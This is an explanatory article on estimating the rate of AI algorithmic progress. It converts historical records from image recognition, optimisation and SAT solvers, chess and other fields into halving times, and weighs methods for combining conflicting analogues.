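# Combining conflicting historical analogues when forecasting AI algorithmic progress

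## What is being forecast and why forecasters turn to other fields

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. Researchers usually measure training computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Better network designs, training procedures and training data all reduce the number of operations needed. Most published figures for language models include the effect of better data because researchers can rarely separate it out using the available records. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats "algorithmic progress" as something of a misnomer in a 2026 issue of its Gradient Updates newsletter and uses the term "software progress" instead.

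Forecasters want to know the rate of algorithmic progress because it is one of three multipliers behind the growth of AI, along with better chips and larger budgets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly factors at about 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which multiply to roughly 11. The algorithmic factor is the hardest to estimate, and forecasters have often borrowed evidence about it from analogues, which are fields with longer records, such as optimisation software, chess programs and image recognition. The computation needed for a given result has halved in about a year in some analogues but has taken more than a decade to halve in others.

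### The measures and the arithmetic

Suppose a laboratory needs 800 units of computation in January 2024 to train a model to a score of 70 on a fixed test. Two years later, using newer methods on the same chips, it trains another model to the same score with 100 units. The requirement has fallen eightfold, or three halvings in 24 months, so the halving time is 8 months. The compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older methods' computation would have to rise to match the newer methods, is 8. If the laboratory now uses 800 units with the newer methods, its effective compute (physical training computation multiplied by the accumulated gain) is 6,400 units in 2024 terms.

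Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the gain from an improvement as an equivalent increase in training computation. They score a model trained with computation C, with and without the improvement, then estimate the computation C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C, and it is specific to a benchmark and a family of models. They estimate that the techniques used to train a language model to follow instructions were equivalent to more than a 3,900-fold increase in training computation on tests of instruction-following, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

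Effective compute, which multiplies computation by a single efficiency gain, makes sense only if that gain is the same for small and large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early effective-compute calculation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the computation of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, measured on image recognition, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called that part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

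Training time can be a misleading substitute for counting operations, because it also falls when code makes better use of the processors. In a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard on eight identical processors, the record fell about 28-fold, from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, and some of that gain came from such code. *Aster* (2026) reports that an automated research system cut a further 1.6 seconds by refining the low-level code that runs on the processors.

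A halving time of h months gives a yearly gain of 2^(12/h) and a gain over n months of 2^(n/h). A yearly gain of g corresponds to a halving time of 12/log₂(g) months.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8x | 181x | 4.4 years |
| 16 months | 1.7x | 13x | 8.9 years |
| 36 months | 1.26x | 3.2x | 19.9 years |

Some papers instead report a continuous growth rate, equal to 0.693 × 12/h, where h is the halving time in months. A halving time of 8.4 months then appears as 0.99 per year, which means a gain of about 2.7-fold a year but is easy to misread as a 99% improvement.

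The difference between the top and bottom rows of the table matters for policy as well as for timelines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 5.5 × 10^23 in five years. If it halves every 36 months, the capability would need about 3.2 × 10^25. Rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation would stop covering that capability much sooner in the first case, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such thresholds must come down as algorithms improve. It cites published estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3x to 60x.

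### The outside view

Borrowing evidence from other fields applies a general forecasting method. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, which is one reason plans overrun. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach" that treats the problem as one of many. Forecasters now call this the outside view, and they call the set of past cases it uses the reference class.

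*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

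Flyvbjerg reduces the method, under the name reference class forecasting, to three steps:

1. Identify a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the case at hand.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the case at hand with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

In forecasts of algorithmic progress, the past cases are fields of computing, the outcomes are their halving times, and the case at hand is frontier language models. A halving time is the time in which the computation needed for a given result halves, and using it can help forecasters compare different fields. A chess rating can't be compared directly with the solution time of a scheduling problem, but each record may yield a halving time. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar observation about development projects in different technologies,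 which are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun.

A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what is known about the particular case. The last two of the five steps in Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure adjust the expert's own estimate towards the class average, according to how well such estimates usually predict. For example, if an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress, made on language models themselves, correspond roughly to the editor's 12,000. The more reliable these estimates are, the less a forecaster should adjust them towards the historical analogues.

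### Why the direct record is not enough

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known direct study, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models, about 231 of which had enough information to use, and fitted an equation relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. Over another five years, halving every 4.5 months would reduce the computation needed about 10,000-fold, while halving every 14.3 months would reduce it about 18-fold.

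The record covers only eleven years, and data before 2017 are sparse. Newer work has not narrowed the range of estimates much. Those that Epoch AI collected have error bars running from about 1.1x to 300x a year. To include a model, a researcher needs its training computation, its release date and a score on some lasting measure of capability. Companies often don't disclose training computation, and models soon reach the maximum score on most tests. With few data points, unusual pairs of models produce absurd rates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training computation, which implies a gain of about 244 million-fold a year. Estimates also vary with the method used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central figures of 6x, 10x and 20x a year from three approaches, as tabulated by Epoch AI.

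A second problem, which more data of the same kind would not fix, is that laboratories choose how much computation to use. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the computation that models need for the same capability. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) shows that if laboratories with better algorithms feel less need to scale up, the fit underestimates the effect of scale and overestimates the effect of time. In his simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% under a moderate correlation of that kind, and as 16.5% when the correlation ran the other way.

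Whitfill also notes that the exponent linking error to the quantity of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. If selection explained the whole gap, which is an extreme reading, progress would be overstated roughly ninefold, and the 8.4-month halving time would lengthen to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

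Ho and colleagues also studied a period in which physical training computation doubled about every six months. New algorithms arrived together with larger training runs, so the data hold little evidence about what algorithms would have achieved without that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. In its experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs are tiny by frontier standards, and the paper extrapolates far beyond them. But if the pattern holds, some of the measured rate of progress came from scaling up a few inventions, and the rate would fall if computation grew more slowly.

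Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by turning to other fields. Commercial optimisation solvers, for example, have a 21-year series of releases that can run on the same machine, so nothing has to be inferred from company secrets. But a solver is not a language model, so its record is less relevant. Kahneman and Tversky faced a similar problem in long-range forecasting, where directly relevant distributions never exist. To forecast England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport in the year 2000, they proposed starting from its then-current share across other advanced technologies and adjusting for the trend. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that they gave little guidance on which cases count as similar enough. This allows what contributors to the forum LessWrong call reference class tennis, in which each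 side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion.

### Three responses to records that disagree

A forecaster who has accepted two analogues, one with a halving time of 16 months and the other with 36, could decide that the first is the better match and use it alone, which gives a 13-fold gain over five years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) does something close to this. It uses the 16-month figure for image recognition as its historical rate, although it also presents a slower hypothetical rate. Using one analogue is easy to explain, but it makes the forecast depend on a single field.

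The usual alternative is to take a weighted average of the records. Averaging the two fields' halvings per year with equal weights gives a gain of about 6.5-fold over the same five years, which matches neither field's record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets its baseline by pooling four estimates, including the 8.4-month estimate for language models and a 9-month estimate for image recognition.

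A forecaster can also treat the disagreement as information about how much fields differ. The forecast then becomes a range wider than 3.2-fold to 13-fold, because the results from two fields are unlikely to be the lowest and highest possible in a third.

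## Converting the historical records to one unit

Few fields publish halving times. Solver companies publish speed-ups, competition organisers publish running times and chess enthusiasts publish ratings, so a forecaster has to convert each record before comparing it with another. The formula for a yearly gain extends to a period of any length. If the computation needed falls by a factor G over T months, the halving time in months is

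h = T / log₂(G)

Separating G from the contribution of faster machines is harder. We can get G almost directly from work on image recognition. Converting chess ratings requires further assumptions, and some well-known records can't be converted at all.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, as their fixed result. Their retrained AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained later designs from public code and calculated the operations each needed to reach that accuracy by multiplying operations per image, images per pass through the data, and the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same images, so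 the number of images per pass cancels and G is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or 44.

A 44-fold gain over seven years implies a halving time of 84 / log₂(44), or 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months, which is the trend through successive record-holding networks. The 44-fold gain depends on some small decisions. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping it there would have made the gain 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. Errors of this kind change the halving time fairly little over a long record. A twofold error in a 44-fold gain is one halving in five and a half, so it moves the result by about three months.

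Halving times are less reliable when they come from short records. Hernandez and Brown also found a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation, which is a halving time of 6 months. For a program that plays the video game Dota 2, they found a fivefold gain in two months, which is a halving time of 25 days. They warn that the Dota result, like a similar one for the board game Go, reflects the work of one research group over a short time.

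Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to 124 published vision models, relating accuracy to training computation, quantity of data and year. The halving time is the period over which the equation's year term raises accuracy as much as doubling computation would. Their central coefficients give 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or about 8 months. Averaging over many resampled datasets gives their main estimate of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute the difference from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months partly to the low accuracy level that Hernandez and Brown held fixed, and partly to better supporting software, which may also have helped the retrained older networks. The interval includes 16 months, so the two results don't contradict each other.

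### Optimisation solvers

Integer programming means choosing whole-number quantities, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route, to minimise a cost within a set of constraints. Linear programming is the easier version that allows fractions. Companies have sold solvers since the late 1980s, and researchers can time old and new releases on the same machine.

Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from about 2001 with solvers from 2020, running new software on old machines and old software on new ones. By the end of the period, according to the summary that Ho and colleagues give, integer programs ran about 1,000 times faster. The conversion takes three steps:

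1. Remove the hardware. Machines became about 20 times faster, so algorithms account for 1,000 / 20, or 50.
2. Count the halvings. log₂(50) is 5.64.
3. Divide the period by the number of halvings. Nineteen years is 228 months, and 228 / 5.64 is 40 months.

Skipping the first step would give 23 months. This mistake is easy to make because many published figures combine gains from algorithms and hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), for instance, reports a combined gain of three to six orders of magnitude in integer programming since the early 2000s. For linear programming, Koch and colleagues found only a ninefold algorithmic gain, which converts to 72 months.

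Longer records give much faster rates. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bob Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi. It shows that integer programming codes became 3.5 million times faster between 1990 and 2019, excluding hardware gains. That is 21.7 halvings in 29 years, or one every 16 months. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2015, or one halving every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown plotted an earlier set of Bixby's results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years.

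The dates of that last series are uncertain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a description that places it in 1996–2017, but Hernandez and Brown state only its length and credit the data to a 2012 article, so the series may well have started and ended earlier. The halving time would be the same. Hernandez and Brown also note that Bixby, who designed the test, had a commercial reason to show progress, but that any problem a solver failed to finish in 30,000 seconds counted as 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look faster than they were and reduced the measured gain.

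*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also drew on Bixby's work. Bixby tested releases of the solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems. He selected these from a library of 2,791 by discarding duplicates, many problems that seemed too easy and a few that seemed too hard. Grace put the rate at roughly one doubling a year, although some releases brought more than five times as much progress as others.

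The halving times of 16 months from Bixby's long chart and 40 months from Koch and colleagues are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because they cover different periods. If both are right about the same quantity, progress before 2001 must have totaled a factor of about 70,000, with one halving every 8 months, and then slowed about fivefold. Different test problems could also produce the gap.

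### SAT solvers

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers compete in regular public contests, and Grace compared the best times from 2007, 2009 and 2011. She concluded that performance rose by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem.

A gain of 5% a year means a yearly factor of 1.05, so the halving time is 12 / log₂(1.05), or 170 months. At 15% it is 60 months. If the percentages instead describe a fall in solution time, the yearly factors are 1/0.95 and 1/0.85, and the halving times are 162 and 51 months. Across both readings, the halving time is roughly 4 to 14 years.

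Progress looks faster in Grace's detailed tables than in her summary. For industrial and handcrafted problems, solution times fell by an average of 19% a year, a halving time of 39 months. For randomly generated problems, they fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile of solution times and 29% at the 75th, which are halving times of 65 and 24 months. Industrial and handcrafted problems improved by 13% a year between the first two contests and 36% a year between the next two, though newer machines in 2011 may explain some of the increase.

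Grace gave each problem equal weight, because the slowest few would dominate the result if she added up total times. The choice affects the measured rate because slow problems improved most. Those that first took more than 100 seconds got 24% faster a year, while those that took less than one second got 9% faster. Bixby's integer programming test added up total times, which probably explains some of the difference between his rate and hers. Grace also notes that her weighting understates progress, since it gives too much influence to problems that happened to be solved quickly in the first contest.

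Retrospective surveys of the same field give very different results. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected solution times for problems he picked to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a halving time of under 5 months. The solution time for another fell from 40.66 seconds to 0.02, a halving time of about 8 months. It is unclear what hardware he used, but no plausible change in hardware could account for gains of that size.

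These figures differ from the competition results in three ways. First, Marques-Silva chose his problems already knowing how solvers had performed on them, whereas contest organisers choose theirs beforehand. Second, his largest gains came on problems where solvers went from timing out to finishing quickly, while Grace's averages exclude problems that nobody could solve in the earlier contest. Third, most of the gains in his tables came before 2003. On two of the harder problems, the 2008 solver was only about 1.4 times faster than one from 2003, which implies a halving time of about 130 months, well within the competition range. One of his problems, c6288, remained unsolved throughout.

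Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, ran solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer, with 900 seconds for each problem. Ho and colleagues report that the two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software had contributed about as much as hardware over some twenty years. Converting this result to a halving time requires an estimate of the hardware gain. Clock speed rose 5.6-fold between the two machines, which would give a halving time of 97 months. The 20-fold gain that Koch and colleagues found over nearly the same years would give 56 months. Both figures fall within the 4-to-14-year range.

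### Chess

Chess programs have ratings on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players corresponds to their chances of winning. To turn a rise in rating into a halving time, a forecaster has to estimate how much extra computation would have produced the same rise:

1. Start with the yearly gain. Grace puts it at about 50 points over four decades.
2. Take the part due to software. Her evidence, which she calls very noisy, is consistent with about half, or 25 points a year.
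3. Find the value of doubling a program's speed. Grace cites a figure of 60 points from online chess forums. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, associate a tenfold rise in computing power with 242 points, and 242 × log₁₀(2) is 73.
4. Divide. At 60 points per doubling, software supplies 0.42 doublings a year, for a halving time of 29 months. At 73 points, it supplies 0.34, for a halving time of 35 months.

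The software share is the weakest input, partly because hardware and software often change together. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps a long-running ratings list, moved to much faster machines just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, and its ratings jumped. The new machines alone added 120 points to the average program's rating.

Adamczewski (2022), as summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that hardware mattered about twice as much as software. That makes the software share a third and lengthens the halving time to between 43 and 53 months. Thompson and colleagues' data on programs from 1957 to 2019 seem to give software an even smaller share. Ratings rose 37.6 points a year and computing power 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, computing power alone would explain 34 of those points, and the remainder implies a halving time of about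 20 years. But the 242 comes from comparing programs written decades apart. The later programs had better algorithms as well as more computing power, so this method attributes some of the software's contribution to hardware.

Christiano (2021), an AI alignment researcher, offered prizes in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* for a measurement that would avoid most of these assumptions. He proposed measuring the least computation a modern program needs to beat an old one running on the old one's hardware, and the least the old program needs to beat the modern one running on today's. One commenter estimated that software accounted for about 70% of progress, because the open-source program Stockfish had gained about 700 rating points in eight years at constant computation. At 70 points per doubling of computation, the computation needed to reach a given rating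 had a halving time of under 10 months. Another commenter objected that matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the rating gain.

The number of points gained from doubling computation also varies. According to the first commenter, it is around 300 at very low computation, 70 in the range where programs normally run, and 30 after about ten doublings. With software adding 25 points a year, the halving time would be 12 years at 300 points per doubling and 14 months at 30.

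### Go, physics, factoring and machine learning

Programs for the board game Go improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and Grace's evidence again suggests that hardware supplied about half of this. If algorithms and hardware contribute equally, the halving time for algorithms equals the doubling time for hardware speed. Hernandez and Brown take the original Moore's law to mean an 11-fold improvement in seven years, which is a doubling every 24 months, so the algorithmic halving time for Go is also about 24 months.

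Grace's survey mainly concludes that algorithmic gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains in many of these areas, which the same shortcut converts to 24 to 48 months. If hardware improved only as fast as Koch and colleagues found, 20-fold in 19 years, the range would be 53 to 106 months. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence" and notes that Grace's findings don't include developments after 2013.

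For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation. Its most striking example is the simulation of spin systems, simplified models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers improved performance by three orders of magnitude and better algorithms added another seven, which gives an algorithmic halving time of 13 months. Grace suspects that the report's examples were chosen to show progress.

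The record for factoring, the problem of splitting a large number into primes, can't be converted to a halving time. That would require knowing the computing time needed to factor numbers of the same size at different dates. The record instead tracks the largest number factored, which grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on these records also rose about 10,000-fold after 1990.

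Grace's machine learning records don't convert either, although machine learning is the field closest to language models. They are mostly accuracy scores. For example, the accuracy of programs that analyse sentence grammar rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 93.2% in 2008, but the records don't include a count of the computation involved. Hernandez and Brown published such a count for image recognition seven years after Grace's survey.

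### Selection for fast progress

Grace warns that her estimates are often optimistic rather than representative. People write about problems on which progress has been fast, and sometimes they want to promote a field or sell a product. Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than vague ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. She therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective analyses, and problems that researchers chose early more than those they chose after seeing progress. By those standards the SAT contests are her best evidence, and they show some of the slowest progress in her survey. Integer programming, by contrast, attracted attention because it had improved so much. Of the related fields Hernandez and Brown know of, it has the largest measured algorithmic progress.

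One commenter on Christiano's post suspected a bias in the other direction for chess. A field can have a long, smooth record only if no breakthrough completely solved its problem, so choosing fields for their long records may favour slow ones. Grace's warning is better supported, but the objection is fair for chess.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduced the problem by sampling algorithms from textbooks. In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president had claimed that gains from algorithms vastly exceeded gains from processors "in many areas", but Sherry and Thompson point out that its evidence came only from linear solvers. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms for the same problem. For 110 of these families, they calculated a yearly rate of improvement from the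 number of steps each algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of problem size, n.

Just under half the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year (a halving time of less than 3.5 months), typically because someone replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially with problem size. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand (a halving time of 143 months), 15% for one million (60 months) and 28% for one billion (34 months).

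The averages hide long periods without change. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to n. That is a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. Averaged over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain gives a halving time of 13 months, the same as the integer programming series, even though there has been no improvement since 1982.

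### The converted records

| Field | Period | Measured by | Design | Result as reported | Halving time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown | Networks retrained to one accuracy level | 44x | 16 months | Low accuracy level |
| Image recognition | From 2012 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Equation fitted to published models | Halving every 9 months | 9 months (4 to 25) | Wide interval |
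| Integer programming | 21 years, dates uncertain | Hernandez and Brown, from Bixby's data | Successive releases on fixed hardware | Doubling every 13 months | 13 months | Test designed by a solver vendor |
| Integer programming | 1990–2019 | Bixby, in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* | Commercial codes, hardware excluded | 3.5 million x | 16 months | Results from a solver vendor |
| Integer programming | About 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | Old and new solvers on old and new machines | 50x | 40 months | Only two dates |
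| Linear programming | About 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | Same | 9x | 72 months | Only two dates |
| SAT, competitions | 2007–2011 | Grace | Best times in successive contests | 5–15% a year | 51 to 170 months | Only four years |
| SAT, retrospective | 1994–2001 | Marques-Silva, in Grace | Times on selected problems | 2,000x and 180,000x on two problems | 5 to 8 months | Problems picked to show progress |
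| Chess | Four decades to 2013 | Grace | Ratings lists | 50 Elo points a year, about half from software | 29 to 35 months | Uncertain software share |
| Go | Three decades to 2013 | Grace | Ratings and handicap matches | One stone a year, about half from software | About 24 months | Assumed hardware trend |
| Physics (spin systems) | 1970–1995 | 2004 report, in Grace | Retrospective estimate | Seven orders of magnitude | 13 months | Example from a case for funding |
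| Factoring | 1970s–2010 | Grace | Largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | None | Computing time also rose |
| Median algorithm family | 1940–2019 | Sherry and Thompson | Worst-case step counts | 6%, 15% or 28% a year, by problem size | 143, 60 or 34 months | Theoretical steps, not running times |

Four doubling times from this range are enough to show how different pooling methods behave: 13 months for integer programming, 16 for image recognition, 36 for chess and 120 for SAT competitions. Over five years, they imply gains of about 25-fold, 13-fold, 3.2-fold and 1.4-fold, respectively.

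The first two figures are published estimates, while the last two, for chess and SAT, are illustrative roundings. The chess figure is 36 months, the slow end of the 13 to 36 month range of halving times that Christiano considers consistent with Grace's six fields. It was chosen because it is close to the 29 to 35 months from the worked conversion. The SAT figure is ten years, a round number within the range of 4 to 14 years. It corresponds to a gain of about 7% a year, below the overall rates in Grace's detailed tables.

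## Checking whether the records measure the same thing

The two records for image recognition cover nearly the same years, yet one gives a halving time of 16 months and the other 9. Since records of the same field can differ this much, some of the difference between fields may also come from how researchers measured progress. Records can differ in the level of performance they hold fixed, the amount of computation involved, how laboratories chose that amount, and the kinds of improvement they count.

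### The level of performance

In an appendix to their study of vision models, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the halving time at five levels of accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet test images for which a model's single best guess is right.

| Accuracy held fixed | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

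The halving time is nearly constant for accuracies up to 80% and then falls sharply, probably because of the form of the paper's equation. The equation predicts accuracy by multiplying a computation term by a data term, and neither can exceed 1. With AlexNet's quantity of data, the central coefficients give a data term of about 0.86 for 2012, so no amount of computation would have taken a 2012 model to 88%. As the data term rises past 0.88 over the years, the computation needed for 88% drops from infinite to finite, and the halving time around that point is close to zero. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year, but it results from the equation's ceiling on accuracy and is no guide to future progress.

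These figures suggest that the low accuracy level Hernandez and Brown held fixed, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's first explanation of the gap from 16 months, explains little of it. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's method gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%. A gap of about eight months therefore remains when both studies hold roughly the same level fixed, and it must come from method or chance. Raising the level from 60% to 80% in Erdil and Besiroglu's method shortens the halving time by only one month.

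Their other explanation, better supporting software, is also doubtful. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster software library reduces the time each operation takes, not the number of operations. The explanation can only work for models whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from processor time, often by assuming that training used 30% of the chips' peak speed. For those models, faster code lowers the estimated computation even if the number of operations stays the same.

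It may matter more that Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network when it reached AlexNet's accuracy, well below the level its designers were aiming for, while Erdil and Besiroglu used published models at the scale their designers chose. Chance alone could also explain the gap, since the interval around the 9-month estimate includes 16 months.

The same check applies to other fields. Christiano points out that chess data are unusually clean because they use one rating scale throughout, whereas image recognition has moved to progressively harder tasks and SAT results depend heavily on the mix of problems. A forecaster can recalculate each halving time at an easy performance level and a hard one. If this changes the halving time by as much as the gap between two fields, that gap isn't good evidence that the fields differ. One workable rule is to fix the performance level at the best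 result available when each record began, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet.

### The amount of computation

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time. Using a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they measured how much computation each variant needed to reach the same prediction error. Changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A newer optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Changing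 the schedule for the size of the updates made less than 5% difference.

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of language model that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to transformers after 2017, the predicted advantage was 3.55-fold and the measured one was 1.33-fold. Their explanation is that the parts of a system are suited to each other, so putting one old part into a new model does more damage than that part did in its original setting. In the LSTM comparison, the predicted advantage equals 4.4 halvings and the measured one 3.0, so a halving time calculated from the prediction would be about a third too short. A forecaster therefore shouldn't pool a record assembled from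 separate inventions with one that compares whole systems.

The total at this small scale was about 76-fold, even after including published estimates for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each input). That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The part of the error that training can remove was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for modern transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Because the transformer's error falls faster, its advantage grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach an easy error level and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. (The figures of 6.3 and 26 given earlier appear to come from a previous version of the paper.) With these exponents,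 each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. When the researchers reversed the four later changes, the transformer's exponent was almost the same, at −0.089, which suggests that those changes help about equally at every scale.

They identified one other scale-dependent change by calculation, the switch to a new rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a tenfold larger budget should go to a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. At the largest scales, following the older advice wastes more compute as the budget grows. The calculation assumes that developers followed that advice, but for many models nobody outside the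 company knows whether they did.

Extrapolated to a typical large training run in 2023, of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gains over an LSTM are as follows:

| Change | Gain | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 8.5 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 1.9 |
| Other changes | 2.6x | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360x | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the halvings. The total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5 and implies a halving time of about 11 months from 2012 to 2023. Better data, tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

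Epoch AI's newsletter notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold (halving times of 15 and 9 months). When they didn't keep that result fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold (32 and 6 months). The two changes still supplied most of the progress in each case. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years studying how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

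The newsletter gives the scale-dependence argument considerable weight but warns against relying on one paper. It adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and that better data would more easily explain this improvement.

### Growth in computation and the choice of baseline

If an invention helps more at larger scales, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues take the computation used for notable models to have grown 4.1-fold a year. Suppose a laboratory trains modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design on budgets that grow at that rate, and never changes the method. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, a halving time of 17 months, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero.

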